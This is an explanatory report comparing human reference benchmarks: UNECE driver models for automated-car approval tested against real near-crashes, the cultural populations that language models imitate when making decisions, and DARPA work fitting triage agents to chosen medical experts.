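v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 m over the lane marking. This amounts to reacting within 0.35 seconds and braking at 6 m/s². The rule applies only if the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

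In situations that such rules don't cover, the system must limit the risks at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. The regulation offers the two driver models as guidance on what such a driver could do. A tester simulates a dangerous situation with a model driving. If the model avoids a crash, the situation counts as preventable and the automated system must avoid the crash too. If the model crashes, the situation counts as unpreventable, but UNECE expects automated systems to avoid some of those crashes as well, so the reference driver sets only a minimum standard.

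The reference driver is a human benchmark, one of the routes from data to constraint described earlier. Regulators could have used crash rates instead, but those are hard to test. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate, based on fatal accidents in Germany, that a car would need 6.62 billion test kilometres to prove that it is about twice as safe as human drivers. A driver model allows testing in simulation, but the quality of the standard then depends on the quality of the model.

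### The Japanese model

The older of the two models came from Japan and describes an alert driver who can only brake. In a cut-in it works as follows:

1. The other car may wander up to 0.375 m to either side of the centre of its lane without causing any reaction.
2. Once it leaves that zone, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
3. The driver takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
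4. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds.
5. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s², close to the most a car can manage on a dry road.

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the car covers 30 × (0.4 + 0.75) = 34.5 m before it begins to brake.

Whether the model crashes depends on the gap to the other car. Suppose the other car is 10 m/s slower and cuts across too quickly for the fixed rule to apply. The gap shrinks by 11.5 m before the model brakes, and by about another 9.5 m before the two cars reach the same speed. The model therefore needs a gap of about 21 m when the other car leaves its zone. With a gap of 20 m the model crashes, so an automated car that also crashes has still matched its reference driver.

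### Which drivers supplied the values

The regulation doesn't explain where these numbers come from. Japan proposed thresholds for the cut-in test in January 2020, according to the document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157*. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) gives the reasoning in its *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver3.0*.

| Value in the model | Where it came from |
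|---|---|
| 0.375 m zone | Sideways movement of cars in real traffic |
| 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk | 20 regular drivers on their second run in a driving simulator |
| 0.75 seconds to start braking | The response time that Japanese police and courts use |
| 2 seconds to collision | UN guidelines for collision warnings |
| 7.6 m/s² (0.774 g), reached in 0.6 seconds | Ordinary drivers with extra training in driving technique |

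The reference driver is therefore a composite, and no single group of people matches it. One value in this standard for machines, the 0.75 seconds, comes from a legal convention about people rather than from measuring a sample. Police and courts use it to judge how quickly a driver could have responded.

Two other values depended on which drivers and conditions JAMA chose. Ordinary drivers without the extra training braked at 0.689 g, but JAMA used the trained drivers' 0.774 g because it wanted a higher level of skill. In the simulator, the 20 drivers took about 0.8 seconds to perceive the risk on their first run. They took 0.4 seconds on their second, when they were already wary of a cut-in after a practice run that drivers on a real motorway don't get. JAMA used the second figure because it wanted the time needed to judge the danger, excluding the time needed to notice that a car was cutting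 in.

JAMA's choices made the standard stricter, which is reasonable if the reference driver is supposed to be better than typical. The 0.8 seconds ran from the start of the cut-in, and a car moving sideways at 1.8 m/s, the highest speed in JAMA's traffic data, takes about 0.2 seconds to leave the zone. A surprised driver would therefore need about 0.6 seconds from that point instead of 0.4. With this delay and the untrained drivers' braking, the gap needed in the example would rise from 21 m to about 24 m. The regulation's driver could then avoid a collision after a cut-in at 22 m, but a surprised driver with ordinary braking could not.

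Wang and colleagues favour data from skilled drivers for the same reason. They interpret "careful" as noticing a risk in time and "competent" as having the skill to deal with it. Everyday driving seldom requires a driver's full skill, so they would measure skill in critical situations. They also warn that an overcautious reference driver would make automated cars too hesitant to be useful.

The reference driver isn't entirely human either. The regulation describes the model as an attentive driver with driver-assistance systems, and JAMA's braking model accounts for automatic emergency braking.

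### The fuzzy model

The other model, the *fuzzy safety model*, brakes in proportion to the danger. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "this gap is unsafe" can be partly true, with a score between 0 and 1.

The model first checks whether the other car is drifting towards the automated car's path fast enough to reach it before the automated car has passed. If so, it calculates two scores. The *proactive* score rises above 0 when the gap is too short for the automated car to stop comfortably if the other car brakes hard. The *critical* score rises above 0 when the gap is too short to slow down comfortably even if the other car keeps its speed. After a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, the model brakes at

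4 × proactive score, if the critical score is 0, or
4 + 2 × critical score, if it is above 0,

in m/s². The hardest braking is therefore 6 m/s², less than in the Japanese model, but it can begin much earlier.

For the same two cars, travelling at 30 and 20 m/s, the regulation's values make the proactive score rise above 0 at a gap of about 110 m and reach 1 at about 71 m. The critical score rises above 0 only when the gap falls below 20 m, which is also the Japanese model's limit of 2 seconds to collision. Between 110 and 20 m, the fuzzy model may brake when the Japanese model would not.

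The check for sideways movement filters out little at these distances. If the other car is 70 m ahead and both cars are 5 m long, the automated car needs 8 seconds to pass it completely. With 1.7 m between their sides, a drift of just over 0.2 m/s is enough to satisfy the check, and the model then brakes at 4 m/s². A car drifting that slowly may only be wandering within its lane.

It is harder to say whom the fuzzy model represents, because the regulation's table attributes the model's reaction time and braking limits to the automated vehicle and lists no drivers as their source.

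### The models against real drivers

Before 2024, nobody seems to have published a test of either model on near-crashes. In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) tested both models on 38 cut-ins from an American study in which more than 3,000 volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras and radar. In each case the driver had braked hard enough to avoid a crash. They reconstructed the event, removed the driver's braking and let each model take over, while the other car followed its original path.

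| | Japanese model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which the model braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Compared with the human driver | Later in 27 of 34 | Earlier in 28 of 38 |
| Median difference in braking time | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

Without braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash, and the Japanese model failed to prevent three of them, or one in eight. Three crashes are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, but the delay in braking is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0012).

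The three crashes happened when the other car moved sideways quickly. Olleja and colleagues explain that the model reacts only to the other car's position and always takes the same time to react, however urgent the situation is. The human drivers often reacted sooner, and 63 percent of them braked while the other car was still entirely in its own lane, compared with 35 percent for the Japanese model. This weakness matters because very fast cut-ins can fall outside the regulation's fixed rule, and the human benchmark is then the standard that applies.

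The fuzzy model had the opposite problem. It braked more than 2 seconds before the human driver in five events, and once it braked for a car two lanes away. If regulators used it as the standard, they might class a crash as preventable only because the model had slowed for an early drift that no careful person would have reacted to. An automated car that copied this behaviour could annoy its passengers and surprise the drivers behind it.

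These comparisons depend on who the human drivers were. Two-thirds were under 35, compared with 32 percent of licensed American drivers, and a third were under 25, compared with 13 percent. Younger drivers tend to detect hazards more slowly. The original study also identified near-crashes mainly by sudden manoeuvres such as harsh braking, so it would usually have missed drivers who saw the cut-in coming and slowed gently.

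Other choices probably made the sample safer. Olleja and colleagues excluded crashes, as well as events to which distraction had contributed, though only three of the 685 events they started with were crashes and only 6.3 percent involved distraction as a factor. They can't be certain of the overall effect, but they believe the sample resembles average drivers, or even less safe ones, more than it resembles competent and careful drivers.

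If they are right, the result is worse for the Japanese model than it first appears, because a competent and careful driver should have reacted sooner than this sample. The fuzzy model's 0.7-second lead is also less of a flaw, since a better driver might have achieved some of it. A sample of roughly average drivers can show that a reference driver is too slow, but not exactly how fast it should be.

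The result of a test also depends on how the tester describes the situation. The regulation reduces a cut-in to a few numbers, such as the two cars' speeds and the other car's sideways speed, and treats them as constant. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, took 362 real cut-ins from German motorways, varied the starting gap, and tested driver models on both the recorded movements and simplified versions. The simplification changed which situations ended in failure, by an amount that depended on the driver model and the definition of failure. Two testers who use the same reference driver can therefore disagree about which crashes are preventable.

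### Average drivers and ideal drivers

The average driver is a statistical figure whose crash rate includes the crashes of people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. The competent and careful driver is a legal ideal, used for example in Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, which treats driving as careless if it falls below what one would expect of such a driver. If most drivers in a town began tailgating, the average would change but the legal standard would not.

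A researcher can estimate average performance from a representative sample. To estimate ideal performance, someone also has to decide which drivers, or which moments of their driving, should count. JAMA used trained drivers for braking and forewarned drivers for perception. The American robotaxi company Waymo instead uses a reference driver, called NIEON, who is not impaired and has their eyes on the conflict. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues explain in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that Waymo fitted NIEON to data on people's natural driving.

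NIEON also handles reaction times differently. It starts to respond when events depart from what the driver expected, so the response depends on how the situation unfolds. According to The Robot Report, Waymo found that models that don't account for urgency predict responses that are too slow in fast-moving situations and too quick in slowly developing ones. Olleja and colleagues found the first error in the Japanese model. They recommend considering Waymo's approach for future benchmarks, although they did not test it on their 38 events.

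Waymo's simulations suggest how much worse actual drivers can be than an attentive one. In 16 conflicts based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 percent and Waymo's own system reduced it by 93 percent. Fatal crashes are extreme cases, so the gap between actual and attentive drivers is presumably smaller in ordinary traffic. Waymo also built both the benchmark and the system that beat it. Even so, an automated car that only matched the drivers in those crashes would have been far more dangerous than an attentive human. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) treats comparison with human driving as only one part of deciding whether a system is ready.

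Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also refers to the ideal driver. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Unlike Regulation 157, the Act contains no reaction times or braking figures. Its standard therefore can't go out of date the way a model can, but a manufacturer can't test a car against the Act alone.

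The Changing Lanes newsletter article *Ten Times Safer* argues that the competent and careful driver is too low a standard, noting that human driving caused more than 40,000 deaths in 2023. It proposes that automated cars be about ten times safer than human drivers overall and no worse than them in any particular set of driving conditions. The death toll is a strong argument against using the average driver as the standard, but a weaker one against using the competent and careful driver, because many of those deaths involved clearly careless driving. The requirement for each set of conditions is useful with either standard, since a good overall record can hide poor performance at night or in one neighbourhood.

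### The 2026 rules and local driving

In June 2026, UNECE's vehicle regulation forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). According to UN News (2026), such a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must document the case that their system is safe and keep monitoring it on the road. This monitoring could reveal errors that a driver model misses.

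The new regulation may give manufacturers more say in choosing the reference driver. A British proposal from May 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have each manufacturer explain how it determines and applies the competent and careful standard. The manufacturer could use a reference driver or judge the system's behaviour in some other way. Manufacturers could then replace a poor model without waiting for an amendment, but they could also choose a reference driver that their system can easily beat. An approval authority would need to know whose data the manufacturer used, and what the drivers were doing at the time, to tell a better model from an easier one.

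Regulation 157 remains in use alongside the new rules, and two proposed amendments would leave the driver models unchanged. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), one would exempt lane-keeping systems that already have approval under the new regulation. The other, due for a vote in March 2027, deals with systems that can operate in several territories.

The British proposal also calls for manufacturers to account for national differences, which Regulation 157's models do not. The Japanese model uses the same 0.4 seconds and 0.375 m in every country, although people in different places may leave different gaps or change lanes more abruptly. *Competent Human Drivers Models for Assessment of Automated Vehicles*, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, offers a method for building models of competent driving from local expectations about matters such as safety, politeness and traffic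 flow, each weighted according to local drivers' preferences. The European project BERTHA has released driver models that represent a range of human behaviour, including cultural influences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026). Neither source gives figures by country, so it is unclear how much a reference driver's values should differ between countries.

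Local data is easier to justify for predicting other drivers than for setting the standard an automated car must meet. In a city where people often cut in at short gaps, the car has to predict this or it will brake too late or too often. But if the regulator also fitted the reference driver to that city's habits, the car could meet the standard while following other cars as closely as local drivers do.

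## Which people do language models decide like?

Unless told whom to imitate, a language model gives answers about values that are closest to those of people in rich Western countries, especially the United States. Telling it to answer as someone from another country only partly corrects the difference. Its choices in experiments are harder to match to any one population, and training it to be a useful assistant makes it worse at predicting what people do. An agent built on a language model therefore starts with a reference population that nobody chose.

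### How a population gets in

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The result is called a *base model*. If a prompt gives no clue about who is deciding, the base model's probability for an action is roughly an average weighted by who wrote the text:

P(action) = Σ (group's share of the text) × P(action | group).

In an invented example, two groups are the same size. One writes 90 percent of the text and takes a certain bet 30 percent of the time. The other writes 10 percent of the text and takes the bet 60 percent of the time. A base model trained on this text puts the probability of taking the bet at 33 percent, although the rate across both groups is 45 percent. Atari, Xue and colleagues pointed out in *Which Humans?* (2023) that almost half of the world's population had no internet access and that English dominates language technology, so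 different groups' shares of real training text are very uneven.

People also influence a model through *post-training*, in which developers train the base model to follow instructions and to give answers that human raters prefer. Societies disagree about what is harmful or offensive, so the choice of raters affects what the model learns. Raters may also approve of behaviour that they wouldn't choose themselves. If they prefer answers that recommend generous offers, the agent may become more generous than the raters are with their own money.

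The third route is *fine-tuning* (further training on a narrower set of data) on data from psychology experiments. The model then learns from the participants, and most participants in such experiments are WEIRD.

People outside a company cannot easily tell the first two routes apart. In *Whose Values Prevail?*, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's answers to 47 questions about values with those of people in 64 countries and territories. A country's wealth was the best predictor of similarity, and being Western also predicted it. Education, industrialisation and democracy did not clearly improve the prediction once the other measures were included. Differences in internet freedom explained part of the pattern, which suggests that training text is one source of the bias. But Qi and colleagues acknowledge that companies may also recruit more raters in countries with a free internet.

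### Values and country prompts

Atari and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT the questions from the World Values Survey, which 94,278 people in 65 countries had answered. They measured GPT's similarity to each country by correlating its answers with people's average answers across 262 variables. GPT was less similar to countries that were culturally more distant from the United States, with a correlation of −0.70 between similarity and distance across the 49 countries with a distance score. Cultural distance accounted for about half of the variation in similarity.

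The same tendency appeared in a simple task. People asked which two of "shampoo", "hair" and "beard" go together can pair hair with beard because they belong to the same category, or hair with shampoo because one is used on the other. GPT's answers to such questions were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. However, on some dimensions of the values survey, GPT's answers were unlike those of any country, so even its closest match could be a poor one.

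Models from outside the West also show this bias. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that both Chinese and American models gave answers closer to American participants' answers than to Chinese participants'. Asking the questions in the participants' own language made little difference.

Designers often try to correct the bias with a prompt such as "You are an average person from Japan answering a survey question." *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) tested such prompts on DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model. The table gives the distance between the model's answers and those of people in each country, so a lower number means a closer match.

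| People in | No country in the prompt | That country in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | 98 |
| France | 153 | 209 |
| Iran | 154 | 126 |
| India | 168 | 81 |
| Japan | 252 | 98 |
| China | 258 | 180 |

Telling the model to answer as an average person from a given country brought its answers closer to those of people there for the four Asian countries, but moved them further away for the other two. When told to answer as an average French person, the model was much closer to Americans (60) than to the French (209). With the Chinese prompt, it was closer to people in Iran, Japan, India and the United States than to people in China. Designers can't assume that naming a country in a prompt will make a model answer like people there.

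Some uses require simulated answers to match the spread of people's answers as well as the average. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that when language models answered as a "typical person", their answers fell among those of Catholic European countries. Naming a country in the prompt moved the answers towards that country's, but not far enough. The models' answers also varied much less than people's do, so these simulated populations contain too few extreme answers to help a designer place a guardrail.

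### Risk and delay

Few studies have tested models on the same decisions as people in several countries. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used lottery choices by 1,307 people in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing. In one lottery, a participant in Sydney could choose between 8 for certain and an even chance of 20 or 0.5. The researchers gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, each participant's age, gender, education, income and city, and had them answer as that person.

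Both models were more cautious than the people they were imitating. They matched participants in Hong Kong and Nanjing less well when prompted in Chinese than in English, even though Chinese was closer to the language those participants used every day. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The samples were also unusual. All 101 participants in Dhaka were men, and most were taxi drivers, so a model could have imitated Dhaka residents in general quite well but not these participants.

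More recent models value people's time differently depending on where those people live. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five models whether a user should accept a payment for delaying an appointment by an hour. It varied the user's country across all 193 members of the United Nations and the payment from $1 to $25, then estimated the payment at which each model switched from no to yes.

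All five models set the highest amounts for Europe, and four of the five set the lowest for Africa. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged $2.30 for African countries and $6.60 for European ones. An agent using those averages as its minimum offers would accept $4 for an African user and refuse it for a European one.

For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, average income explained more than 80 percent of the variation between countries. A score for people's patience explained less than 30 percent in every model. Economists often value time by the wages a person could have earned, and willingness to wait for money differs from willingness to wait for an appointment, so these results don't show that the models are wrong. He and colleagues did not ask people in these countries what amounts they would accept, so nobody knows which amounts come closest.

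The wording of the prompt could affect a model's answer more than the country did. With two versions of the prompt, Mistral-Large-3's continental averages were between about $9 and $18. With a third, the amount requested was $25 in all 193 countries.

### Training a model on people's choices

A more direct way to get human-like decisions is to train a model on human decisions. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, using *Psych-101*, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices. They rewrote each participant's session as text, including the instructions and every choice in order. They then fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices and called the result *Centaur*.

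Binz and colleagues made Centaur by adding new parameters to Llama, equal to 0.15 percent of the original number, and training only those. They trained it to predict people's responses, not the instructions. They used 90 percent of the participants for training and tested Centaur on the rest.

The researchers measured the model's error by its *negative log-likelihood*, which is the average of −ln(p) over all responses, where p is the probability the model gave to what the person did. Lower is better. Raising e to the power of minus the error gives the typical probability the model assigned to a person's response.

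| Model | Error | Typical probability of the actual response |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Specialised models from psychology | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without fine-tuning | 0.58 | 56% |

Centaur predicted people's choices better than the specialised models, including a version of prospect theory, in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices well when the researchers replaced the spaceships in a familiar task with magic carpets, added a third option to a two-option task, and tested logical reasoning, which was not in the training data.

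These tests provide little evidence about whether Centaur would predict how people from other populations behave, because the participants it was tested on came from the same experiments as those it was trained on. Binz and colleagues say that Psych-101 is still strongly biased towards WEIRD people. An agent calibrated to Centaur would inherit that bias, but a user who heard only that the model was trained on data from 60,000 people might expect it to represent everyone.

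Adding more participants of the same kind would not help much. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and found that each doubling of the data brought a smaller improvement. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their 70-billion-parameter copy of Centaur on new participants in experiments from the training data. On 18 experiments outside the training data, only three of the 14 beat the best model without fine-tuning. They conclude that the range of experiments limits these models more than size does. They didn't vary the range of populations, which could limit the models in a similar way.

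### Is Centaur a model of the mind?

Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) reply that Centaur predicts behaviour without explaining how the mind produces it. They argue that the method behind it could fit almost any data with a regular pattern and so rules out nothing, whereas a theory of memory rules out some results, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones. Centaur also stops learning once its training ends, and it does not specify how long a mental step takes.

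Binz and colleagues had tested Centaur on a task where participants had to predict another player's moves. Centaur predicted 64 percent of human moves but only 35 percent of moves by an artificial player with matching statistics. This shows that Centaur is tuned to human behavior, but it doesn't answer the criticism of the method, since the same training on the artificial player's moves might have produced a good model of that player.

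Another objection is that the text versions of the experiments differ from what participants saw. Some original tasks used pictures or timed signals, and Orr and colleagues point out that nobody has given the text versions to people. If people would choose differently when reading a text version, Centaur has learned to link that text to choices its readers would not make.

Some critics also suspected that Centaur ignores the task and continues the pattern of a person's earlier choices. Oh and Gobet tested this on their own models by hiding what participants saw and what feedback they received. This removed 75.7 percent of what the models had learned and pushed their performance below chance, so the models were using the task. Oh and Gobet use such models to estimate how much of people's behaviour can be predicted at all, and therefore how much room psychologists' theories have to improve,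 but they don't regard the models themselves as theories of the mind.

A designer who only wants to predict people may not need a theory of how the mind works, but building an agent that acts like people is harder. Centaur's prediction of a participant's next choice is based on that person's actual earlier choices. When Centaur acts alone, it generates each choice using only its own earlier ones, so its errors can build up.

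The evidence on whether the language model Centaur decides like people is mixed. In a task with two uncertain options, Centaur acting alone scored 54.1 on average, compared with 52.8 for people. In another task, it reproduced the human mix of those who plan ahead and those who repeat whatever was rewarded last time. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for planning ahead, so it may produce the same mix in another way.

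*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. Participants have to work out a rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur kept using old rules after they changed, and abandoned correct ones, much more often than people did. It would therefore be a poor base distribution for this kind of task.

### What post-training changes

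*Psych-201*, the successor to Psych-101, contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants. It adds experiments on language and economic games, studies of children and adolescents, and more cross-cultural research, including a learning task run in 11 countries. Many entries record the participant's age, nationality or questionnaire answers. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare base and post-trained models from three open families, Qwen, Llama and Olmo.

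The base models predicted people better in almost every comparison. Binz and colleagues express the difference as *Cohen's d*, which divides a difference between averages by the typical spread of the values. The average was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. These are small effects, but they have grown with each generation of Qwen:

| Generation | Loss from training to follow instructions (d) |
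|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The base models improved over the same period, so the growing gap comes from post-training. Post-trained models may give the likeliest choice too high a probability, but that alone would not explain why they also picked people's actual choices less often. The losses were largest in reasoning and language tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then removes them.

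Post-training can make a model better or worse at predicting human decisions, depending on the setting. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining and other games with several rounds. The base model predicted people better in 213 comparisons and the post-trained model in 22. The post-trained model was the better predictor about four times as often as the base model for games played only once, and about twice as often for choices between lotteries.

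Shapira and colleagues think post-trained models predict that people will behave as they should. Those predictions are accurate when people are close to the textbook answer, as they often are in a simple one-off choice, but not when people retaliate or return favours. Post-trained models also did better in the first round of the longer games, before the players had any history to react to. The transcripts in Psych-201 cover whole sessions, which may be one reason the base models did so well there.

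A designer who wants a human-like base distribution has a reason to start from a base model, at least for repeated interactions. For an agent that should avoid human errors, the similarity lost in post-training may be an advantage. Binz and colleagues report their results by type of experiment, not by country, so post-training could move models further from some populations than from others without these results showing it.

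### Describing a person to the model

*Persona prompting* means describing a person to a model and asking it to respond as that person. Binz and colleagues tested whether this helps to predict individuals. Before each transcript, they added a short interview with whatever they knew about the participant, such as age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers. This had almost no effect on prediction (d = −0.02 to 0.02). The effect was no larger in studies of children and adolescents, where age is known to affect behaviour.

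The models also had the participant's earlier choices from the same session, so the test shows only that a description adds little to a record of what someone has done. It doesn't measure how useful the description would be without that record. The result for nationality is unsurprising, since most of the variation in patience and attitudes to risk is within countries.

Fine-tuning helped more than personas did. Centaur, a fine-tuned model, predicted people's behavior better than its base model did on Psych-201 experiments that it had not been trained on, with an average d of 0.28.

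*Chiron*, a model from Peking University, learns from people's own records, such as questionnaire answers and personal writing. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) report in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* that it correctly predicted 50 percent of individuals' answers and choices, compared with 39 to 42 percent for leading general models. To teach it how groups vary, they also invented respondents whose answers matched the averages and spreads published for 63 experiments. A model trained this way can reproduce the published variation, but if an experiment included only students, the invented respondents will vary as students do.

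### Simulating people outside the West

Some researchers use language models to stand in for people who are hard to reach. González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, created "synthetic cultural agents" for six small-scale societies, including the Hadza, the Machiguenga and the Aché. A program searched the web for descriptions of each society, and a language model turned them into a cultural profile. GPT-3.5 then played the dictator and ultimatum games as a member of each society, 100 times for each decision.

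González Bonorino and colleagues compared general patterns in the agents' behavior with published field studies, but did not test how closely the numbers matched. Some patterns agreed. For instance, the Machiguenga and Tsimane agents were more selfish than the Aché agent, and no agent was purely selfish. But all the agents rejected offers in the ultimatum game more often than real people did, and the real Aché and Tsimane rejected none.

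The researchers suggest that the profiles may reflect changes since the fieldwork, such as more contact with markets. Only new experiments with the people themselves could test this. The profiles also drew mostly on WEIRD writers, in sources such as Wikipedia and National Geographic, so the agents may behave as outsiders expect these societies to behave. Because the field results were published long before GPT-3.5, some of the agreement could come from text about the experiments in the model's training data.

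One of the six societies, the Yanomami, had never played these games, so their results could not have been in the model's training data. González Bonorino and colleagues recommend testing the method on such a society by recording the agents' choices before running the experiment in the field. Until someone does this, the agents are better for planning studies than for setting limits on other artificial agents.

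*Beyond WEIRD* (2025) compared GPT-4's simulated survey respondents with real ones in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates on questions about sustainability, financial literacy and women's employment. On average, the simulated answers were reasonably similar to the real ones in all three countries, but the correlations between them tended to be weaker outside the United States. Simulated respondents were also more progressive and more financially literate than real ones, and this bias was stronger for simulated Americans.

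### Whom the benchmarks measure

Testing whether agents behave like people requires human results for comparison, called *human anchors*. In August 2026, Raad Bin Tareaf ran groups of agents through well-known experiments on cooperation, bargaining and how conventions form. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports results for 12 open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the findings may not hold for the strongest models.

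The agents often started like people and then diverged. In one game, four players repeatedly decide how much to put into a common fund. People give about half of their money in the first round and about 15 percent in the tenth. Eight of 11 models gave about as much as people in the first round, but none did in the tenth. Most of them gave more as the game went on.

Small changes in prompt format also had large effects. In a repeated game where two players choose whether to cooperate, swapping the order of the two actions in the prompt lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. A designer measuring how similar that model is to people could therefore get very different results depending on the order used.

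Bin Tareaf warns that the anchors come overwhelmingly from WEIRD samples, mainly university participants in Europe, North America and Israel. Three of the seven anchors also rest on a single experiment, including the estimate that 21 to 25 percent of a group must adopt a new convention before everyone else follows.

Which models pass can depend on the human average used as the anchor. For the ultimatum game, Bin Tareaf used an average human offer of 40 percent, and only one of the 12 models came within the allowed five points of it. If the anchor were the Aché average of 48 percent, seven models would pass and the one that had matched would fail. Two others offered 22 percent, close to the Machiguenga average of 26 percent. "Human-like" therefore has no fixed meaning in such a test until someone specifies which people supplied the anchor. A model can match one average by chance, so these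 results don't show that the models decide like the Aché or the Machiguenga.

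## Can an agent be fitted to chosen experts, or to several groups at once?

Language models can imitate a chosen kind of decision maker fairly well on written triage problems, provided they are given an attribute that describes that person, such as risk aversion. Military medical staff tend to trust an agent more when it decides as they would. Serving several groups with one agent is harder, because a setting halfway between two groups may suit only one of them or neither.

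### Triage without a right answer

Medical triage means deciding whom to treat first when there isn't enough help for everyone. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, some physicians relied on checklists and frailty scores, while others mentioned free beds and respirators, or experience they couldn't fully put into numbers. If one medic treats two patients who will probably survive and another treats the one closest to death, both may be competent. Unlike with chess players, a designer can't decide which medic to copy by checking their accuracy.

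In the Moment, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, tries to build agents for such decisions. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) describes a method adapted from medical imaging. Radiologists disagree about where an organ ends, so researchers compare a computer's outline with the spread of outlines that radiologists draw. Similarly, In the Moment researchers give difficult scenarios to trusted people, measure the attributes behind their choices, and check where an algorithm's answers fall in the resulting distribution.

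*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes how one of the teams measured attributes such as the priority a medic gives to saving as many lives as possible. Each question presented casualties and a choice of actions, and medics who scored high on this attribute favoured the patients most likely to survive. When the team summarised the target as a single number, even agents designed to match it perfectly typically scored only 0.3 to 0.5 out of 1. A single number can't distinguish a medic who always takes a middle course from one who alternates between extremes.

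The team therefore compared whole distributions, using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. If P is the person's distribution of choices, Q the agent's, and M the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

Divergence ranges from 0 bits, a perfect match, to a maximum of 1. In an invented example, a medic chooses the action that saves more lives 80 percent of the time. The divergence from the medic is 0.11 bits for an agent that always chooses that action and 0.61 for an agent that never does. Estimating such a distribution takes many answers. Cohn and colleagues thought they needed 30 to 50 questions per person in each scenario, but they used fewer and smoothed the results into a curve.

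### Matching an attribute

The programme's early work included a set of 62 written triage scenarios. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) chose six attributes from earlier research and interviews with triage experts.

| Attribute | What a high scorer does | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follows the rules even when this seems wasteful | 3 |
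| Fairness | Treats people alike, whatever their group, status or past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Accepts a somewhat worse average for a narrower range of outcomes | 8 |
| Continuing care | Stays with current patients instead of switching to new ones | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favours patients who behaved well or were not to blame for their injury | 12 |
| Utilitarianism | Tries to save the most people | 21 |

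Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios. Whoever wrote a scenario also labelled its options as high or low on the attribute, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels. The models therefore had to match a definition of the attribute, not choices that medics had actually made.

Even a label that is meant to be obvious can depend on whose risk counts. In one scenario, a medic with an inexperienced assistant faces six casualties. If they treat all six together, each patient has a moderate chance of survival. If they split up, the medic's three patients have a high chance and the assistant's three have a low one. Hu and colleagues label the split as the risk-averse choice. If "moderate" means 50 percent, "high" 90 and "low" 10, and the patients' outcomes are independent, both options save three people on average. The standard deviation is 1.2 people for treating everyone together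 and 0.7 for the split. The label is therefore right if the medic is concerned with the total number of survivors, but a medic who wants to avoid leaving anyone with a 10 percent chance could call the split reckless.

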